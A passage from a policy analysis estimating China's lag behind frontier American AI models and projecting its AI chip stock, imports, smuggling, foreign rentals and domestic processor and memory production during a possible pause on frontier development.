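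A single number also hides large differences between fields. K3 was close to the frontier in coding but far from it in cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by the British and American government testers, tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. K3 never ran code of its own choice on the target, while the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached between 28 and 29.

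Measured in months, Chinese models trail about as far in cyber capability as they do in general. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 result that puts the lag at six to seven months.

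Benchmarks may also miss much of what makes a model useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra's average grade was 17 points below Fable 5.2's, although the two are about level on the ECI. If two American models with similar index scores can differ this much, a Chinese model that matches them on the index may still be some way behind in the research work that would help it advance further.

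### A starting lag for the estimate

It is defensible to place Chinese models six to nine months behind the best public American ones in early December 2026, and seven or eight months is a reasonable single figure. The lower end requires Chinese companies to have kept up their earlier pace since K3. The upper end assumes that they have gained little since then and gives more weight to private tests. Epoch AI's long-run average of seven months and CAISI's estimate of eight both fall within the range. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which uses data from before the autumn releases, gives four to eight months for open models.

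Estimates of a one to three month lag come from indexes that favour China's strongest fields, from comparisons made just after a big release, or from people who give no method. The true frontier includes unreleased models and is further ahead than the public one, perhaps by two to three and a half months if Anthropic's internal models are typical, although Chinese companies may have unreleased models too.

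The lag of six to nine months can also be measured in points, which matters once the leader stops. The best public American score was 160 six months before December and just under 158 nine months before, so China would have to gain 14 to 16 points to reach the present record of 174. At the American frontier's pace from 2024 to 2025, that would take 11 to 12 months.

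## Counting the AI chips China already has or can still obtain

China could gain those 14 to 16 points at the American pace only if it had enough chips for the training runs and experiments. Nobody knows exactly how many it has, so analysts estimate how many reached China by each route, convert them to H100-equivalents and add them up.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria converts chips to H100-equivalents using Epoch AI's method, which divides each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to comply with export controls, counts as 0.15, so 1.5 million H20s count as about 224,000 H100-equivalents.

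H100-equivalents measure arithmetic and ignore memory and software. The H20 has unusually fast memory, and Zakaria thinks it is arguably better than an H100 at running finished models, so a count in H100-equivalents understates how well China can serve users with its H20s. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Chinese developers prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is buggy, unstable and poorly documented. The count therefore overstates how well China can train on its own chips.

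### The count to the end of 2025

China bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the first American export controls in October 2022. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips but nearly the same arithmetic speed, and sold about 237,000 of them in a year. After the United States banned those in October 2023, Nvidia replaced them with the H20, which it sold until April 2025. Including a few AMD chips, legal imports come to about 460,000 H100-equivalents. Zakaria is more confident in this number than in the others because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue.

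Smuggled chips are much harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total in two ways. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and adjusts for false allegations and cases nobody detected. The other multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handles. Combining the two gives 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval is wide mainly because the share of smuggling that is detected could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Zakaria's lower estimate of 452,000 assumes fewer of the chips were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

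Chinese companies had made about 904,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei made more than three quarters of them, and Alibaba, Baidu, Cambricon and several smaller firms made the rest.

Chinese companies also rent chips in data centres abroad. Tencent, for example, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Blackwell chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Zakaria estimates that all such rentals total about one million H100-equivalents. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a range of 670,000 to nine million and thinks the low end is more likely. Her upper limit is all the compute available for commercial rent worldwide.

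| Source of chips, to the end of 2025 | H100-equivalents (ChinaTalk) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria's ChinaTalk colleague Nick Corvino instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models. He also arrived at 2.8 million, but warned that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. A reader of Zakaria's article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit operations, or half as many if he or she meant 8-bit operations. The 16-bit figure is not far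 from Zakaria's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

### China's share, and the stock in December 2026

Published figures for China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 15%, mostly because they count different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's count of all chips inside China comes to about 9% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, close to the 10% in Epoch AI's newest data. Adding the chips China rents raises the share to 14%.

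The AI Futures Project estimated the 2024 split at 75% for the United States, 15% for China and 10% for everyone else. It used a different method, so the drop in China's share from 15% to 10% is weak evidence by itself, but Epoch AI also finds that China's share has fallen over time.

These counts all end before December 2026, so the current stock can only be roughly estimated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* says the world's stock tripled in 2025, which implies that about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were new that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that sales grow about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, chipmakers sold about 33 million in 2026, and the world now has about 53 million.

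IFP estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would acquire at least 21 times as much newly made compute as China in 2026. If the American share of the 33 million is 72%, or 24 million, China probably made about 1.1 million. Licensed imports add perhaps 100,000, and smuggling another 300,000 to 500,000 if it continued at the 2025 rate. That brings the stock inside China to between 3.3 and 3.7 million.

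Applying Epoch AI's 10% share to the world total gives a higher figure of 5.3 million. A reasonable working figure is four million chips in China, plus about one million rented abroad. The United States would then have nine or ten times as many chips as there are in China, while Epoch AI's shares imply a factor of seven.

### Which chips China may buy or rent

The American rules loosened in January 2026 and tightened in November. Until January, the Commerce Department presumed it would refuse any application to sell advanced AI chips to China. Since 15 January it has reviewed applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case, though Blackwell chips remain off limits. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the conditions include enough supply for American buyers, testing by an independent American laboratory, and safeguards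 against remote use by people the rules exclude. The government also charges a 25% tariff when the approved chips pass through the United States.

Few H200s have reached mainland China. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, and King reports a cap of 75,000 chips for each, or up to 750,000 in all. Deliveries were still negligible in July (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending 25 October, or roughly 100,000 at $25,000 each. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume (Reuters, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

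The Chinese government is also holding back imports because it wants companies to buy Chinese chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites two people who said about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. At $25,000 each, they would be worth $15 billion, six times what Nvidia reported selling in its latest quarter, so the 600,000 figure may be too high. If it is right, Beijing could add 15% to the chips on the mainland by approving the shipments. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips have already passed the American controls.

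Chinese companies could legally rent AI chips almost without limit until 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Tencent's Japanese contract covers the equivalent of about 37,500 H100s.

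The rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat matters most to operators who expect to buy more American chips. Others might honour their Chinese contracts, many of which run for five to seven years. The Commerce Department is taking comments on the rule until 19 January and could still change it.

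### The largest single site

The chips in a training run must exchange data quickly, so the size of a country's largest sites also matters. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, which implies almost 1.2 million for Colossus 2.

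Horinger grew from 19,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026 to 81,000 in August as two more buildings began operating. It should reach about 104,000 by the end of the year and 141,000 in early 2028. But the capacity of the world's largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, Horinger would have less than 3% of the largest site's capacity by early 2028.

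China could train larger models than the 7% figure suggests, because its chips are spread over many sites and could be combined. Horinger holds about 2% of the chips in China, and chips in the United States are similarly spread out, with about 3% at Colossus 2. China could move chips to one site or link several sites with fast networks, but both take time, and linking makes training somewhat less efficient. Mixing Huawei and Nvidia chips in one training run would be harder still, because they use different software.

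### Repeating a frontier training run

Companies do not publish the size of their latest training runs, so this example assumes that a current frontier run uses 400,000 H100-equivalents for three months, or 1.2 million chip-months. That number of chips is in the middle of the range of cluster sizes that CSIS said American companies were moving toward. China could supply the same total with fewer chips by running them for longer.

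The table below assumes a national stock of four million. It also assumes that 45% of the stock serves customers, as in Gan's model, and that the training run takes all its chips from that share. One column assumes that China's chips train as efficiently as the leader's, and another assumes that they do half as much work because of weaker software and slower connections.

| Share of China's stock | Chips | Months at equal efficiency | Months at half efficiency | Customer capacity lost |
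|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 200,000 | 6 | 12 | 11% |
| 10% | 400,000 | 3 | 6 | 22% |
| 20% | 800,000 | 1.5 | 3 | 44% |
| 40% | 1.6 million | 0.75 | 1.5 | 89% |

China has enough chips to repeat one frontier run, even at half efficiency. A fifth of its stock could complete the run in three months, though Chinese companies would lose almost half the capacity they use to serve users. Assembling the cluster would be harder, since it would need 800,000 H100-equivalents, ten times what Horinger has today.

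The experiments before a final training run take many more chips than the run itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and used about half its compute that year for research, including training, and the rest to serve users. That would put roughly 850,000 chips in research, about a fifth of China's present stock. OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If it quadrupled again in 2026, the company now has about 3.4 million chips for research, nearly as many as all of China has.

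### Putting the chips into one project

How China divides its chips can matter as much as how many it has. On the same assumptions, OpenAI used about 1.8 million chip-years for research in 2026. A Chinese company with a tenth of the national stock would need four and a half years to do that much computing. A national project with half the stock would need 11 months, or 22 months at half efficiency. Better algorithms would shorten all these times.

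If the government took half of every company's chips for a national project of that size, each company would have to cut its own research, its service to customers or both. Some would lose the revenue they use to buy new chips. The chips are also spread across many buildings and owned by competing companies, so the project might spend its first months signing agreements and moving equipment. But it would save the compute that rival companies now use to run the same experiments.

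China has more reason to concentrate its AI chips on catching up during a pause than it does now. While the American frontier keeps moving, a concentrated effort might narrow the gap only temporarily. During a pause, China could concentrate its chips for a year, catch up, and then return them to their previous uses.

### What a pause changes

A pause on frontier development does not by itself stop the leader's companies from selling or renting chips to the holdout, and it might even encourage them. A cloud company that rents chips to a Chinese laboratory could say it is serving outside customers, as the AI Futures Project's proposal requires. The November rule would prevent most such rentals if the government enforced it. A pause agreement would be safer if it distinguished selling access to an existing model from renting out chips, because a laboratory can train new models only with the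 chips.

Smugglers could also bring China chips that a pause leaves idle. If a pause idled a tenth of American AI chips, that would be nearly four million, about as many as there are in all of China. If smugglers obtained a tenth of those, China would gain almost 400,000, roughly as many as they smuggled in all of 2025. Epoch AI reports that smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and smugglers would make more on each chip because a glut would lower what they pay.

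The pausing states could instead tighten controls, and rented chips are the easiest to deny. A data centre operator can cut off a remote customer in a day, but nobody outside China can recall chips already there. If controls tighten and rentals end when the pause begins, China would have about four million H100-equivalents, plus whatever its factories add. If rentals continue, Beijing lets in the chips waiting in Hong Kong, and 400,000 idle chips leak, China would have six million. A government could determine much of that difference before it agreed to pause.

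### Have the controls failed?

Four years after the first chip controls, Chinese models are still only months behind American ones. Some critics conclude that the controls have failed, and that a pausing country could not rely on them to slow a country outside the pause.

The conclusion depends on Chinese companies having built those models on Chinese chips alone, but about two thirds of the compute in ChinaTalk's count came from foreign chips that China bought, smuggled or rented. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed China to buy. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, told the outlet that the training may have happened in data centres abroad. Zakaria doubted that Chinese companies could use rented chips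 for large training runs, because data takes longer to travel over long distances. That delay should matter little, since the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with others in the same building. The Carnegie Endowment also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia.

The controls seem to have limited how many chips China has. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s would give China more AI compute than it could produce domestically until at least 2028 or 2029. Ten approved companies would presumably have bought far more than 100,000 H200s in a quarter if both governments had allowed it.

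The critics are right that a limited supply of chips has not kept China from building strong models. Better algorithms and the chance to learn from American models have made up for part of the shortage. The controls also had a large gap until November 2026, because Chinese companies could legally rent the chips they could not buy. If the new rule closes that gap in February, Chinese developers will have to train their next models mostly on chips inside China, and any slowdown should begin to show in the models they release later in 2027.

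## Projecting China's own chip and memory production

If controls cut off imports, smuggling and foreign rentals, China's stock of AI chips can grow only as fast as its own factories make them. An AI chip needs a processor, memory and a package that joins the two, and whichever is scarcest limits output.

### From wafers to computing power

A chip factory prints many copies of a processor on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 mm across, and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies. Some dies have defects, and the yield is the share that work. The supply of processors limits a year's output to

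chips = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip.

Memory also limits production, to the amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) available divided by the amount each chip needs. The factory can make only as many chips as the lower of the two limits allows, and it loses some of those in packaging. The computing power, in H100-equivalents, is the number of finished chips multiplied by the performance of each.

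Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm² each, and a wafer has room for about 143 of them. Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across the wafer,

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area).

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone processor with a yield of 70%. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre, and at that rate 35% of the Ascend 950's dies would work. One wafer would supply 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips.

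The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has two dies of about 665 mm² each. The same calculation gives only 14 good dies per wafer, enough for seven chips. A 910C has about 80% of the computing power of an H100, and a 950 has about half. But a wafer of 950s provides more than twice as much computing power as a wafer of 910Cs, because it yields many more chips. This is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950.

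### Advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet light

SMIC, China's largest foundry (a company that makes chips to other firms' designs), produces most of the country's advanced processors. It prints them by lithography, which uses light to project a pattern onto a silicon wafer. The newest lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC therefore has to use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, whose light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres.

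DUV light cannot draw the finest lines of an advanced chip in one exposure, so SMIC splits the pattern across several. Every extra exposure takes machine time, and a small misalignment between exposures can ruin a die. Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that this method severely reduces yield and raises the cost of each chip (Chan 2026).

The lack of EUV machines also limits how small SMIC can make its transistors. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. Nvidia's new Rubin chips fit about 224 million, because the Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes them with EUV machines. SMIC therefore needs about twice as much silicon for the same number of transistors. Its next process, N+4, should increase density by only 20%.

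Chips from older processes also use more electricity for the same work. A teardown of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor showed that the N+3 process had become denser but was still much less efficient than foreign processes (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). Semiconductor Engineering's *China GenAI who will fill the vacuum* finds that Huawei's CloudMatrix, which links 384 Ascend chips, uses four times as much power as Nvidia's 72-chip system for the same output.

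### How many processors SMIC can make

SMIC does not publish its advanced capacity. Chan cites a report in the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that SMIC, its rival Hua Hong and several foundries linked to Huawei want to raise advanced production from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within one or two years. Those figures are almost certainly monthly, because Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year, and every ten million need about 31,000 wafers at roughly 320 working processors per wafer.

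At 20,000 wafers a month, the foundries would make 240,000 a year. If 100,000 of those went to phone chips, then at a yield of 35% the other 140,000 could supply processors for 3.5 million Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only 1.5 million AI chips of all types in 2026, so on these numbers China has processors to spare.

Other analysts think processors are the main constraint. Chan calls advanced fabrication China's primary bottleneck. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes chip designers competing for the same production lines. The disagreement depends largely on SMIC's yield. At a 15% yield, the same 140,000 wafers would supply only 1.5 million chips, with none left for Huawei's competitors.

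Huawei's past output is a poor guide to China's own chip yield, because many of its processors came from Taiwan. CFR says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024, and suggests that most or even all of Huawei's 910B and 910C chips may contain these dies.

SMIC's financial results show strong demand but give little information about advanced chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, SMIC's factories ran at 93.7% of capacity and the company told customers to expect higher prices. Third-quarter revenue reached a record $3.19 billion. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the company credited AI-related demand, but the products it named were power-control chips, specialty memory and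 controllers, which can use older processes.

### Chinese lithography machines

China is trying to build its own DUV and EUV machines. Chan reports that SMIC has begun testing the country's first immersion DUV machine, the type that advanced processes need. The machine comes from Shanghai Yuliangsheng, a company with links to Huawei. He also cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but he expects commercial use to be years away. Epoch AI thinks Chinese machines that can make denser chips will probably not arrive until after 2030.

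A working Chinese DUV machine would matter sooner, even though it would not make transistors smaller. SMIC could expand without buying from ASML and would be less exposed if foreign suppliers stopped servicing its existing machines. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls for governments to close loopholes that include the sale and maintenance of DUV equipment. If a coalition of pausing states cut off maintenance, it could reduce output at existing Chinese factories, whereas a ban on new machines would affect only later expansion.

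### The memory shortage

HBM is hard to make because each stack needs thousands of vertical connections through its memory dies. The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix and the American company Micron supply it to Nvidia. The United States stopped them from selling HBM to China in December 2024. By then, Chinese companies had stockpiled about 13 million stacks, most of which Epoch AI assumes went to Huawei.

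Epoch AI estimated how Huawei would find memory for its 2026 chips.

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile, stretched by smuggling |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Together these chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s. About 44% of that depends on foreign HBM, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Epoch AI acknowledges that its smuggling estimate is speculative, because it rests on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors.

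Huawei designed the 950 around the shortage. The 950PR and 950DT have the same processor, but the 950PR can move only 1.6 terabytes of data a second to and from memory, compared with four for the 950DT. The 950PR suits the first stage of answering a request, when the model processes the user's text and does a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches. The 950DT suits the second stage, when the model generates its answer and has to fetch much of the data in memory again for every word.

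Sources disagree on whether the 950PR has HBM. Epoch AI infers that it doesn't from its low bandwidth and from a photograph that seems to show the memory too far from the processor to be HBM. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* says the chip has 128 GB of Chinese HBM, and Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, also say the one they tested has HBM. If these two sources are right, China already makes far more HBM than Epoch AI thinks, though of a slow type.

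Future HBM supply depends mainly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker. Epoch AI uses estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that CXMT put 5,000 wafers a month into HBM at the end of 2025 and should reach 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. XMC, a smaller company, makes perhaps a tenth as much. An AI chip is finished about five months after its memory wafer enters the factory, so wafers that CXMT starts after July 2027 won't add to that year's chip output.

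The government could order CXMT to convert more of its ordinary memory lines to HBM, since HBM takes up less than a tenth of its capacity in 2026. Conversion would be slow because CXMT also needs equipment to make the vertical connections and stack the dies, and export controls cover some of that equipment.

### Comparing the forecasts

Anthropic's *2028* cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures match the aggressive case in CFR's December 2025 forecast, but *2028* presents them simply as a finding. CFR's median case is lower. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter controls, but here it quoted the figures more favourable to Huawei.

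| Forecast | Main assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CFR, median case | Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026 and 2 million in 2027 | Under 3% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026, 1% in 2027 |
| CFR, aggressive case | Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027 | 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory | Huawei makes 1.5 million chips in 2026, using up its foreign HBM | Under 4% in 2026 |
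| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | CXMT expands as SemiAnalysis expects, and Huawei gets 65% to 75% of its HBM | About 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 |
| Bernstein | Measures China's market, not computing power | Chinese chips have 55% of the market in 2027, and capacity exceeds demand by 2028 |
| Morgan Stanley | Measures sales in dollars | Chinese firms supply 86% of a $67 billion market in 2030 |

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 is halfway between CFR's two cases. Epoch AI's method is more informative for later years because it calculates how many chips the memory supply allows, whereas CFR assumes a number.

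China's own chips could reach 55% of its market simply because Nvidia's sales there collapsed, so the investment firms' optimistic forecasts of market share don't show how many chips China can produce. Forkast nonetheless treats Bernstein's numbers as evidence of a permanent shift in the global chip market. Bernstein's prediction that capacity will exceed demand by 2028 is a stronger claim, but the evidence from 2026 does not support it. Huawei postponed its overseas launch because it could not satisfy Chinese customers, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

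Morgan Stanley's forecast implies rather slow growth. According to Wccftech, the bank estimates domestic suppliers' sales at $21 billion in 2026. Sales would reach $58 billion (86% of $67 billion) four years later, a less than threefold increase. Computing power could rise faster if each dollar bought more of it.

We can at least check the estimates for past years against sales figures. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips. Chan says Huawei made about half of the Chinese chips sold in 2025, which would be about 825,000 chips, and Epoch AI independently estimated 800,000.

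Huawei brought the Ascend 960DT forward to the first quarter of 2027 and plans to launch the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). It plans to double the performance of each chip with every generation. Since SMIC's transistors will barely shrink, most of the gain must come from larger dies or more dies per package, which use more wafers and create more chances for defects. Launching earlier also does not add factory capacity. Huawei admitted at the event where it announced these plans that supply could not keep up, according to Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026).

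### An estimate for 2027

The table below applies the calculation to all Chinese companies together. It uses the Ascend 950 as the typical chip and leaves out foreign memory. The middle estimate of HBM wafers follows SemiAnalysis' expansion path with the five-month delay. Epoch AI's figures for 2026 imply roughly 250 GB of usable HBM per wafer after all losses, and the middle case assumes CXMT improves on this. The other ranges are rough judgements.

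| Input for 2027 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers a month for AI chips | 8,000 | 15,000 | 25,000 |
| Dies per wafer | 143 | 143 | 143 |
| Die yield | 25% | 35% | 50% |
| Packaging yield | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| **Chips that processors allow** | **1.2 million** | **3.6 million** | **9.7 million** |
| HBM wafers in the year | 300,000 | 420,000 | 550,000 |
| Usable HBM per wafer | 250 GB | 350 GB | 500 GB |
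| Chips with HBM, at 96 GB each | 0.8 million | 1.5 million | 2.9 million |
| Chips with slower memory | 0.5 million | 0.75 million | 1.2 million |
| **Chips that memory allows** | **1.3 million** | **2.3 million** | **4.1 million** |
| Performance per chip (H100 = 1) | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| **Output in H100-equivalents** | **0.5 million** | **1.1 million** | **2.4 million** |

Performance per chip varies because some 950s fall short of their specification. Shan and Patel found that Huawei sells many versions of the chip and pairs its weaker processors with its weaker memory. The high case assumes that some of the output is the faster 960.

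The middle estimate for China's 2027 output, 1.1 million H100-equivalents, is no higher than its probable output in 2026. CXMT's expansion roughly replaces the foreign HBM that Huawei has used up, so China's output could stay flat in 2027 even if the expansion goes to plan. If Nvidia doubles its 2026 output of 23 million H100-equivalents in 2027, China would make 1% to 5% as much as Nvidia that year, with a middle estimate of 2.5%.

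HBM supply affects the result most. With the other inputs at their middle values, varying both the number of HBM wafers and the memory from each wafer gives a range of 0.8 to 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Varying the assumption about chips with slower memory gives a range of 1.0 to 1.4 million, as does varying performance per chip. More processor wafers would not raise output in the middle case, because there would be no memory for the extra processors. If die yield were 15%, however, processors would run out before memory, and output would fall to about 0.8 million.

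Smuggled HBM would add to this production. Every 100,000 additional Ascend 950DTs would need about ten million gigabytes of HBM and provide 50,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. Epoch AI also tested an extreme case for 2028, in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as it gets from Chinese suppliers. The smuggled memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei would still produce only 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

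### Running models on Chinese chips, and training them

DeepSeek announced on 1 December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, and it published the software it uses to run the model on them. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reports that, over a two-hour period, a typical user waited 277 milliseconds for an answer to begin and then received about 138 tokens (pieces of words) a second.

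The response times are good, but the published input rate is easy to misread. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026) reports that each chip handled 929,600 input tokens a second. About 97% of those came from text the system had already processed and stored, such as earlier parts of a conversation, so each chip read only about 26,000 new tokens a second. The chips were 950DTs, the version with faster memory, of which Huawei has relatively few.

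Training demands more of chips and their software than serving users does. If a chip serving users fails, the system can send their requests to another. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step for weeks, and one slow or faulty chip can hold up the rest. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia.

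Sources disagree about how good Huawei's software is. Epoch AI says CANN, Huawei's set of programming tools, is still years behind Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. Shan and Patel call Huawei's software ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on it by 2027 or 2028. They tested the chips and examined code that DeepSeek released on 30 September, months after the R2 failure. But DeepSeek's engineers are unusually skilled, so its success does not mean that other Chinese companies could do the same.

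Huawei also compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its next system links 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's standard system links 72. Every chip in Nvidia's system can communicate with every other at full speed, but distant chips in Huawei's share connections that can become congested. Performance therefore depends on software that keeps most traffic between nearby chips. CFR reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, although its specifications suggest it should reach about 80%.

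Training on Chinese chips appears to be becoming practical. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If those chips were about as powerful as Ascends, they would equal 25,000 to 40,000 H100s. This is a large run, but at most a tenth of the 400,000 H100s assumed earlier for a current frontier model.

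An Ascend chip that only serves users can still help China catch up, because it frees an Nvidia chip for training. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) cites brokers who expect this split. If 45% of China's four million chips serve customers, domestic chips could eventually take over 1.8 million H100-equivalents of work. In the middle case, all the chips China makes in 2027 could serve users and free other chips for research. The ability to train on Chinese hardware therefore matters less in the first year than in the third, when new Chinese chips could far exceed what customers need.

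### Electricity

China has plenty of electricity for its chips, even though they are inefficient. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's Horinger data centre has 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, the 1.1 million H100-equivalents in the middle case for 2027 would need 2.3 gigawatts, less than 0.1% of China's generating capacity of more than 3,000 gigawatts.

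*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that the country's power construction could help it narrow the gap. Extra power certainly makes inefficient chips more useful, since a Chinese company can run hardware that an American company short of power would reject. But surplus electricity cannot replace missing memory. Electricity could matter more if the leader's data centres ran short of it during a long pause.

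### Output over one, three and five years

In a one-year pause, most new Chinese chips would come from production lines that already exist. A new factory takes about two years to build and equip, and then needs time to reach a good yield. The new chips would also arrive gradually. If China made 1.1 million in 2027, on average only about half of them would be available during the year, adding 14% to its present stock of four million.

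The expansion matters more in a longer pause. The table below assumes that a pause begins in January 2027 and uses the three results for that year as starting points. Output then doubles every year in the middle and high cases and grows by 50% a year in the low case. The table counts only chips that China makes itself.

| Length of pause | Low | Middle | High | New chips as a share of China's stock, middle case |
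|---|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.5 million | 1.1 million | 2.4 million | 22% |
| Three years | 2.6 million | 8 million | 17 million | 67% |
| Five years | 7 million | 35 million | 76 million | 90% |

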